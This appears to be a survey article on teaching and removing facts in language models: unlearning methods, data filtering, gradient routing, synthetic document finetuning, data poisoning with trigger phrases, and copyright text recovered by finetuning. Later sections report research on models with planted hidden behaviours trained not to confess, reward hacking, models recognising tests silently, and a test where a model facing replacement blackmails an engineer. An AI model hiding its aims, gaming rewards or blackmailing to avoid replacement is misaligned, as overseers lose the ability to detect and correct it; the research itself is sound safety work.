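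Whether direct editing is much faster than finetuning depends on the finetuning method. On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT took 8.7 seconds per fact and ENCORE took 3.4 seconds, both far faster than training on thousands of documents. But the improved finetuning of Gangadhar and Stratos took only about 1.4 seconds per fact on GPT-2 XL, about the same as a ROME-style editor on that model.

The most basic limitation of direct editing is that ROME and MEMIT compute a fact's key from its subject alone. If one MEMIT batch contains both "Zorvathine melts when cooled" and "Zorvathine was discovered in Oslo", the two facts share a key but need different values. The least-squares formula then fits the average of the two values, which may express neither fact well. A universe context with twenty claims about the metal would make this problem much worse.

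| Consideration | Direct editing is a good choice for | Finetuning is a good choice for |
|---|---|---|
| Number of facts | One fact, or one large batch with MEMIT or a later editor | Hundreds or more, shuffled together; updates over time with replay or merging |
| Complexity of the fact | One subject, one relation and a short answer | Several claims about one subject, conditions, or a whole scenario |
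| Compute and data | A few seconds per fact and no written examples | Seconds per fact for short runs, or hours when the model needs thousands of documents |
| Use in reasoning | Direct questions and their rewordings | Practical tasks and consequences, if the examples are varied |

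## Removing facts and keeping them from being learned

Sometimes a model should not know a fact, because the fact is private, copyrighted or dangerous. Directly editing the model is a poor way to remove it, since masking a few of the edited weights can bring back the old answer. The safest approach is to keep the model from ever learning the fact, but only someone who controls pretraining can do that, so everyone else has to try unlearning.

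### Never learned, lost or unspoken

A model may fail to say how Zorvathine melts because it never learned the fact, lost it, or still has it in its weights but doesn't state it. Training a model to reply "I don't know" can easily hide a fact without removing it. *K-Bench* (2026) describes the same risk for methods that change the model's input, activations or output while it runs, but not its weights. These methods preserve general abilities but may leave the underlying knowledge intact.

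A recall test can't distinguish the three cases. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a definition that can. Let $Y$ be the right answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after training, and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The fact is gone if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from random variation in training. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model either, so practical tests look for signs that the fact is still there.

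### Filtering the training data

The simplest way to prevent learning is to remove every document that contains the fact. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for a whole subject, the biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used harmless questions from the same field as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their filter works in stages:

1. **Make a blocklist.** A language model extracts key terms from about 24,000 scientific papers on the subject.
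2. **Search every document.** A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. About 92% of documents pass at this stage, at very little cost.
3. **Classify the rest.** A small model, finetuned on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, estimates how likely each remaining document is to belong to the subject. Documents above a fixed threshold are left out.
4. **Pretrain from scratch** on what remains.

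O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist caught, 8.4% of the pretraining documents. When the researchers scored each possible answer separately, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on questions about the subject. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge or common sense, and it took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

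Multiple-choice scores were harder to interpret because always picking the longest option scored 46% on the original four-option test. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

A model trained on filtered data can still use the removed information if it appears in the prompt. For example, a model that never read about the metal Zorvathine in training will answer questions about it correctly once a search tool finds the metal's safety data sheet.

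Filters also miss some hazardous documents and flag harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier from the *Deep Ignorance* project caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. If 10,000 documents state a hazardous fact, such a filter leaves 200 of them in the training data, which may be enough for a model to learn it.

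### Masking the loss on a passage

Filtering discards a whole document even if only one sentence in it is a problem. With the loss masking used in finetuning, the developer can mask that sentence alone. Masking every token of the document would have the same effect as filtering it out.

Masking a statement of a fact can fail because the rest of the document can imply it. Suppose a memo gives Zorvathine's melting point, followed by an instruction to remove the Zorvathine brackets before the cold room goes below −10 °C. If the developer masks only the melting point, the model still learns much of the fact from the instruction. The developer therefore has to mask text that implies the fact as well as text that states it. Labelling errors have the same effect as in filtering, because the model trains normally on any mention the developer fails to mask. O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents,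 so their results don't show how well masking alone would work.

### Sending the fact to weights that can be deleted

Masking keeps all the weights from learning a passage. Gradient routing instead lets a few chosen weights learn it, so that the developer can delete them later. In its simplest form, each weight $i$ gets a mask $m_i(x)$ that depends on the text $x$:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta \, m_i(x) \, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

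For text about Zorvathine, the mask is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for the rest.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a version with three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add extra neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch. On chosen tokens in labelled texts, reduce or even reverse learning in the original part of those layers, so that the extra neurons do most of the learning.
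3. **Ablate.** Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on other texts to repair the damage.

One test of this used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and tried to remove what it had learned from stories that mention forests or trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, routing removed more than filtering did. When all of them were labelled, filtering was the most robust to further training. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

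Routing tolerates missing labels because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned to predict words about forests, they also help predict unlabelled forest stories. The model then makes only small errors on those stories, so its other weights learn little from them. In another experiment, the researchers routed only the token "California" to a single number in the model's internal state. After training, tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also closely associated with that number.

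Shilov and colleagues improved the method in December 2025. Their version, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of every layer for the target subject and treats three groups of text differently:

| Text | Weights the model uses | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as safe | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
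| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Training on safe text without them prepares the model for their removal.

To measure the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, then removed its knowledge of Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 965,000/144,000,000, or about 0.7%. With filtering it would have been 100%, because a model learns normally from every document that the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

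They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. At any given level of performance on general articles, routing left the model worse at biology than filtering did, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Routing used about 5% to 6% more computation. These models are tiny, and the researchers measured loss instead of asking the models questions, so the results don't show what a large model could still answer.

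Two more recent papers extend the idea. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) gives each labelled subject its own module, so a developer can train one model once and then remove any of those subjects from it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) routes updates into adapters on a frozen pretrained model and tests models with up to 32 billion parameters.

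Routing helps much less when the model already knows the subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied the masking rule of Shilov and colleagues to a pretrained model, and the model still scored 68.4% on a biology test after the deletion. The rule keeps new text from changing the original weights but doesn't remove the knowledge they already contain. The paper's own method moves existing knowledge into removable parts of the network, but a substantial amount remained in the rest of the network until a further cleanup step.

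### Raising the loss and scrambling the activations

Most unlearning methods finetune the model on a forget set, which contains the facts to remove. The most direct one, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the loss, so that each step makes the fact less likely. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on a retain set of texts the model should still handle well:

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

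The first term has no natural stopping point, because the loss on "cooled" can rise without limit. As the word's probability falls from 50% to 1% to 0.0001%, its loss rises from 0.7 to 4.6 to 13.8. Training may keep changing weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer, until the model writes nonsense. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduces this problem by pushing less hard once a text is much less likely than under the original model.

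Raising the loss only on the tokens that contain the fact made no significant difference when Deeb and Roger tried it with the years of historical events, though it might be expected to do less damage.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations instead. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations in a middle layer, $u$ a random direction and $c$ a fixed size. For a forget text $x_f$ and a retain text $x_r$, the loss is

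$$L = \|h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h_\theta(x_r) - h_{\theta_0}(x_r)\|^2$$

The first term replaces the activations for texts about Zorvathine with meaningless ones, and the second keeps the activations for other texts close to those of the original model. Circuit breaking, a related method, trains LoRAs to make the activations for forget texts orthogonal to the original ones. Either method can stop a model from answering while leaving the fact in its weights, because later layers no longer receive the usual activations.

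### Overwriting a fact with a false version

A developer can also teach the model something false in place of the fact. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) taught Claude 3.5 Haiku false information about four dangerous topics, including how to make a poison and how to make an illegal drug. They used the document pipeline that Slocum and colleagues later adapted. The model still refused to help when asked directly, but when the researchers used a prompt designed to get past its refusals, it almost always gave the false version.

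The side effects were small. General abilities, including college chemistry scores, stayed about the same, but a measure of safe behaviour fell from 0.96 to 0.90. An automated attack also got past the finetuned models' refusals but not the original's, though the answers it obtained were always false.

O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar at a larger scale, without the same success. They had a model rewrite their collection of biology papers to include errors, and mixed the results into the last phase of pretraining. This made filtered models slightly slower to learn the subject later, but it often raised their scores on the biology test instead of lowering them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers taught the models enough about the subject to guess better on the test. They point out that rewriting each paper separately probably gave the models no coherent false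 belief. By contrast, Wang and colleagues based their documents on each topic on a single universe context, so the documents agreed with one another.

The two experiments also tested different things. Wang and colleagues checked which version of a fact the model stated, but a model can state the false version while the true one remains in its weights. They suggest a stricter test of whether the model can learn, through finetuning, to tell the falsehoods it was taught from truths.

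### Invented authors as a test bed

Ideally, a model that has unlearned a fact behaves as if it had never been trained on it. Checking this for a fact from pretraining would require another pretraining run without that fact. With invented facts, an experimenter can avoid that run by teaching the facts through finetuning, removing some of them, and comparing the result with a model finetuned only on the rest.

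Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, built the best-known benchmark of this kind. GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. The researchers finetuned Llama-2-7B and a smaller model on all of them, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. For each question $q$ they computed a truth ratio,

$$R = \frac{\text{average of } P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|} \text{ over five false answers } \hat a}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

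where $\tilde a$ is a reworded version of the right answer and the exponents correct for length. A low ratio means that the model prefers the truth. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the ratios of the unlearned model with those of the model that never saw the forgotten authors. A value below 0.05 means that the test can tell the two models apart.

Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent, gradient difference and two other methods. With two invented authors to forget, no method reached a forgetting score of 0.05. With more authors, some runs scored well on forgetting, but the models became unusable. One model answered a question about an author's future plans by describing a successful series "running running running". Gradient difference damaged the model's knowledge of the other invented authors most, its knowledge of real authors less, and its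 general knowledge hardly at all.

Later in 2024, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* achieved a forget quality of 0.99 when removing facts about two authors. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two authors provide only 40 questions, and the test then detects a difference at the 5% level only if the cumulative distributions of the two sets of ratios differ by about 30 percentage points at some value. For 20 authors, with 400 questions, a difference of about 10 points is enough.

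*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto test bed for unlearning, but TOFU omits much of the real problem. The experimenter knows exactly which texts the model learned each fact from and has a perfect retain set, and the goal is always to forget everything about a person rather than a single detail. Most importantly, the model learned the facts in a short finetuning run just before it had to forget them, whereas a fact from pretraining may have appeared in thousands of documents, among many related facts.

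### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger's relearning test also works on facts learned in pretraining. It requires a set of independent facts, where knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others.

1. Unlearn all the facts.
2. Retrain the model on four fifths of them.
3. Test it on the remaining fifth, which it has not seen since the unlearning.

If the model can recall those last facts again, they must have stayed in the weights, because the retraining data didn't contain them. For invented metals, one could remove the melting points of 100 metals, reteach 80, and test the model on the other 20. The test can't work on Zorvathine alone, since retraining on its melting point would teach the fact again.

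The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the remaining fifth after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger tested Llama 3 8B on the years of historical events, general knowledge and a set of biology and security questions. They used gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that reduced accuracy on other questions by at most 5%. The recovery rate was at least 88% in every case, so these methods had mostly hidden the facts instead of removing them.

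They also finetuned the model on the birth years of invented people and then removed those facts. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. An untrained model scored at most 31% on the same questions after retraining, which suggests that those two methods left almost nothing to recover. Unlearning that works on TOFU may therefore fail on knowledge from pretraining, although the comparison rests on a single finetuned dataset.

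To check the test, Deeb and Roger built a model in which the facts were certain to remain after unlearning. They taught it birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. Failing to recover facts is weaker evidence that they are gone, because if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some may not reveal the others.

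### Results since 2024

The best results now come from models that never learned the subject properly in the first place. Shilov and colleagues trained their Wikipedia models on a mixture of biology and other text, and measured how many biology tokens each one needed to match a model with no restrictions:

| How the researchers limited biology | Biology tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| RMU after pretraining | 13 million |
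| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

This test differs from Deeb and Roger's because the training text also teaches biology from scratch. The filtered models, which had read little biology, show how long that takes, and the RMU model was about seven times faster. Part of the routed model's resistance may come from its slightly worse general performance, since in the later stages it relearned at about the same rate as a comparable model with the weaker filter.

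On a much larger scale, O'Brien and colleagues' models, pretrained on filtered data, resisted relearning for 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia text brought back knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed, but it didn't do so in the filtered models. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection, because circuit breaking also made models worse at using information about the subject when it appeared in their prompts. No combination held up when models were both trained further and given the relevant text in the prompt.

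Unlearning after training has improved as well. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how the optimiser updates each weight matrix, and it slowed relearning for every unlearning method it was tried with. Combined with NPO, it kept the model close to one trained without the forget set, even after finetuning on a tenth of that set. Training such a comparison model takes little compute only when the facts were learned in finetuning, so the result may not extend to knowledge from pretraining. Knowledge that seems to be gone can still often be recovered, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes current unlearning techniques as fragile.

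### Where removal stops mirroring teaching

Mathematically, gradient ascent is finetuning with the sign of the update reversed, and removing facts shares several problems with teaching them. Both can change closely related facts more than distant ones, and both work better when the training data include texts that should stay the same. Both also need to be tested with new wordings, since a model may learn or lose only one way of stating the fact.

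But removing a fact, unlike teaching one, has no definite target. A model being taught that Zorvathine melts when cooled should say so, and the loss is lowest when it does. If the fact is to be removed, nobody knows exactly what the model would have said had it never read about Zorvathine. The loss on the true answer rises whether the model switches to "I don't know", a wrong temperature or gibberish.

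It is also harder to show that a model has lost a fact than that it has learned one. If a model correctly answers several held-out questions that nobody could guess, it has learned the fact. But no number of wrong answers can establish that a fact is gone, because another question or a little more training might bring it back. Removal has to block every way of reaching the fact, including working it out from its consequences, while teaching only has to make the fact available in the ways users need.

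This also explains why it is hard to remove facts from models deliberately even though they easily forget them by accident. After O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts in a row, it could no longer answer most questions about the early ones, but traces of them remained in its probabilities. That is a serious failure if the model is meant to use the facts, and it would also be a failure if the goal were to remove them.

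A fact taught in a separate LoRA is the exception, because deleting the LoRA restores the earlier model exactly, as long as nobody has merged it into the original weights or trained those weights further. Anyone who expects to withdraw a fact later should therefore keep its LoRA separate from the start.

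## What control over learned facts is used for, and its risks

Companies finetune models on new facts to keep the models up to date. Safety researchers do it to build models whose secrets they already know, and AI developers have begun doing it to teach a model how it should behave. The last use is the least predictable, because the model has to both recall what it has learned and act on it.

### Recent events and private documents

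Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six open models with one to eight billion parameters by continuing pretraining on educational web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff. They then tested the models with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions based on daily news. Scores on events after the cutoff rose in five of the six models, by 0.043 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on older events rose by 0.027, and scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. The models probably forgot little because most of the pages came from web addresses already in earlier collections, so training on them worked as replay.

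Even in OLMo2-7B, which improved most on average, 13% of the true-or-false answers about new events went from right to wrong, while 25% went from wrong to right. Some of the changes in both directions were due to guessing. It is also unclear how much the models learned about particular events. Scores still rose by 0.028 on average on questions from articles published after the last training page. Öncel and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had not just memorised pages. But it also suggests that much of the improvement came from something other than knowing what had happened, as in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests with invented events.

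In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of invented news events set between 2030 and 2035, such as typhoons and a World Cup, that avoids contradicting what models have already learned. GPT-4.1 wrote articles about the events, along with questions that each had a good and a bad answer. When the data could not answer a question, the good answer was to decline. Training on the questions made the good answers more likely than the bad ones.

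Three models finetuned on 542 facts answered between 65% and 79% of questions correctly, compared with 54% to 63% for the best methods that put facts in the prompt. The finetuned models did better on harder questions, especially those about an event's consequences, which the prompted models declined to answer 44% of the time. Prompting worked better on direct questions, mostly because the finetuned models got exact numbers wrong. Adding ten retrieved facts to the finetuned models' prompts fixed this, so the best system used both methods.

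Retrieval remains the better choice for private documents. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) compared retrieval with finetuning on questions derived from car industry data, and retrieval consistently gave better answers. With retrieval, open models did about as well as expensive commercial ones, which helps a company that wants to keep its documents in-house. Retrieval also lets a company withhold a document from employees who lack permission to read it, whereas a model that has learned the document may repeat it to anyone.

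### Models with a known secret

To test methods for finding a model's hidden aims, researchers need models whose hidden aims they already know. Marks and colleagues used synthetic documents to build such a model in 2025. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues then built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench* (2026). Each has one of fourteen hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country.

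Half of the models learned their behaviour from chats that demonstrated it. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which an assistant called PRISM-4 behaved that way. A system prompt then identified every model as PRISM-4. Training on descriptions of the behaviour was enough to produce it.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before they were trained not to confess, the models trained on documents admitted what they were doing on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on chats did so on about 9%. The stronger of two kinds of training against confession reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

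An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Using only ordinary chat, the agent made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs. The most effective tool, which used another model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text instead of answering as an assistant, raised this to 58%. The tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, but on models trained on chats its advantage largely disappeared after the stronger training against confession. Testing a tool only on models trained on documents could therefore make it look much better than it is.

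Some tools also produced useful evidence that the agent failed to exploit, because it used the tools too rarely or could not tell real clues from noise.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. With so few models, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 44% to 100% for the detection rate and from 0% to 66% for the false-alarm rate. The saboteurs had also not been trained to hide what they did. Subtler properties are harder to detect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that recognises tests without mentioning it, and none of the interpretability methods tried could reliably detect when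 it did this.

### Teaching a model its own character

Documents about an assistant can also encourage behaviour that its developer wants. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* describes an early experiment at Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues on reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They wrote one set of documents describing a Claude that often does this and another describing a Claude that never does, with no demonstrations in either. In a small Claude model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell from 4.1% to 2.9% with the second. Realistic post-training, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, removed nearly all of the most harmful effects and weakened the others.

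In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on fictional stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. In one test, the model faces replacement and could blackmail the engineer responsible over an affair. Training on the documents and stories together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a small Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

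Giving reasons also worked better than only showing the right action. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation, its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the transcripts more often included ethical reasoning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports weaker effects. OpenAI trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs choose the right action, and another on documents in which they choose the wrong one. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then received the same training in reasoning, with no safety training.

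| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions similar to the documents | The copy trained on good examples did best, and the one trained on bad examples did worst |
| Conversations | The two trained copies usually scored about the same, and at least as well as the third |
| Tasks carried out as an agent | No significant difference on average |

On one conversation test, the copy trained on bad examples behaved better than the one trained on good examples. OpenAI suggests that both sets of examples may have made the model more aware of alignment failures, which could help it learn good behaviour later.

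The two companies' results may differ because Anthropic's documents explained the principles meant for the assistant itself, while OpenAI's told stories about other AIs. The later training also differed. The choice of test may matter too. OpenAI's trained copies clearly differed on only two conversation tests, and on one of these, the blackmail test, the good examples did help. The fall from 65% to 19% may therefore be larger than the improvement to expect on other tests, although Kutasov and colleagues also found improvements on a broader automated assessment.

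### From stating a belief to acting on it

Learning to reward hack can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, which is a form of emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting can prevent this by stating in the training prompt that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. *Shallow Beliefs* tests whether synthetic documents can give the same protection in advance.

In the experiment, researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws. Afterwards, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking in answers to direct questions, in related tasks and in debates. Reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests then taught it to cheat.

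The documents did not protect the model from misalignment. On a combined measure of misalignment, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs with neither documents nor inoculation prompts scored lower, between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

Documents did work in a second experiment, where about 19,000 of them gave reward hackers a new trait, a preference for answering ethical questions by judging actions by their results (consequentialism). After a model trained on these documents learned to cheat, it gave consequentialist answers much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone.

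*Shallow Beliefs* concludes that synthetic documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an existing one. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model and one training environment. The documents may also have strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct, since the model behaved worse on one test even before it learned to cheat.

Training on documents teaches a model to predict text that contains a statement. Acting on the statement requires more:

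- **The model has to recall it without a reminder.** Some finetuned models state a fact when asked but ignore it in a task.
- **It has to apply the statement to itself.** Kutasov and colleagues found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, even after training on the constitution.
- **The statement has to outweigh what the model learned before.** The documents in *Shallow Beliefs* contained about 200 million tokens, whereas pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions.

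A model may not respond to later training as its stated beliefs suggest. A gradient step changes the weights that affect the rewarded behaviour, whatever the model says about that behaviour. If some of the weights that make cheating more likely also make other misconduct more likely, rewarding cheating can increase both. An inoculation prompt, which allows the model to cheat during training, may help because the model can learn to cheat when allowed without becoming more willing to misbehave in general. Developers who train a model on documents to influence the effects of later training therefore have to test it again after that training.

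### Planted falsehoods

Anyone who can get text into a model's training data may be able to influence what it learns, a technique called data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes what were then the largest experiments on poisoning in pretraining, run by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents. The models learned from these documents to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

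The attack did not work reliably with 100 malicious documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The same pattern appeared in smaller finetuning experiments.

This does not mean that 250 documents can teach a model a false fact. A rare trigger phrase appears in almost no other text, so the model sees little else that shows what should follow it, whereas a false claim about a common medicine contradicts many true statements in the training data. Even in finetuning, where the documents are mixed with much less unrelated text, Slocum and colleagues usually needed thousands of them to teach a false fact. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the 250-document finding holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

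Two other studies come closer to testing false facts. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining models on plausible misinformation. At poisoning ratios of 50% to 100%, more than 55% of answers changed from true to false, while overall performance did not fall. Those ratios are very high, but much smaller ones can also do harm. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, and scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

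Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks answers against a database of medical relationships. It caught about 92% of unsafe answers, but about 19% of the answers it flagged were safe. Keeping false text out of the training data is also hard. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted on public web pages can pass common quality filters and end up in pretraining data.

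Users are unlikely to notice such errors. A finetuned model usually gives no source and presents a planted falsehood in the same way as anything else it has learned, whereas Sutradhar and Roger's prompted models usually named the prompt as their source. Hallucinations caused by finetuning without intent to deceive are just as hard to spot. General benchmarks can miss both kinds of error, so developers need to test models on the subjects where errors would do the most harm.

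### Protected text that finetuning brings back

Finetuning can also make a model reproduce text that it learned in pretraining but normally does not output. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, as a commercial writing assistant might. They then gave the models summaries of passages from copyrighted books that were not in the finetuning data.

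Models finetuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami reproduced text from books by more than 30 other authors. The longest continuous passage was over 460 words long. Before finetuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row from the 81 test books.

The models reproduced as much as 85% to 90% of the words in some books. This measure counts every match of at least five words and combines 100 attempts at each passage, so a high score does not mean that a model could write out nearly the whole book. In the tests on other authors' books, about 77% of the words counted were in matches of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. But there were serious exceptions. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of the children's novel *Coraline* in matches of at least 50 words.

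To find out where the text came from, Liu and colleagues also finetuned models on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, and on machine-written stories. Woolf's novels had about the same effect as Murakami's, while the machine-written stories had very little. This is probably because training on text the models had already memorised in pretraining made it easier for them to reproduce other memorised text.

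Llama 3.1 405B provides further evidence because its pretrained and instruction-tuned versions are both available. The pretrained version reproduced much of the books and the instruction-tuned version very little, but finetuning on Murakami restored most of the lost recall. The safety training had mostly hidden the text, as many unlearning methods hide facts. This matters in copyright cases because some US courts have considered whether a developer's safeguards prevent copying.

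Personal information may carry a similar risk. Liu and colleagues cite two studies that found a comparable effect after finetuning on texts containing personal data. Developers should therefore check a finetuned model for protected text even if their own training data contain none.

### Whether to give models false beliefs

Teaching a model something false can be useful in safety work. Researchers can use it to study how a model behaves when it believes nobody is monitoring it, or to overwrite hazardous knowledge. Wang and colleagues also gave models with harmful goals false beliefs that led them to take specific actions, which made the models easier to catch. If the method worked on more capable models, a developer could mislead a dangerous model about the security measures around it.

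Critics argue that finetuning a model to believe falsehoods damages trust between developers and models. Pretraining data and user messages inevitably contain falsehoods, but finetuning is one of the few ways a developer can give a model reliable information. If a model learns that its developer also uses finetuning to deceive it, it has reason to doubt everything it learns through finetuning. Critics also expect the false beliefs to be brittle, because a capable model may notice that they don't fit with the rest of its knowledge.

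Proponents reply that developers can tell the model they have used the method without revealing which beliefs are false. A lecturer could similarly warn students that some course material on dangerous viruses is deliberately wrong, without losing their trust on other subjects. Critics answer that the model would learn from the warning that its developer is willing to deceive it during training.

The researchers who developed the method recommend caution in using it outside research, and telling the model about any such use. One reason is that a research model runs in few copies, whereas a released model may run in millions, so deceiving the released model would far more often violate any preferences it has. The other is that developers may one day need a released model to believe them, for example when they offer it a deal in return for admitting that it has harmful aims.

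However, the boundary between research and release is hard to maintain. Researchers often make experiments look like real use, so a released model may treat real use as a possible experiment. Proponents concede that distrust could spread this way. Researchers could test this by telling one copy of a model that its training included false documents on one subject, then checking whether it trusts its developer less on other subjects than an uninformed copy does.

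Beliefs taught with synthetic document finetuning (SDF) don't always hold up, which is also a practical reason for caution. When a belief fails in a research model, it spoils an experiment, but if a developer relies on a false belief to control a dangerous model, its failure could leave people unprotected.
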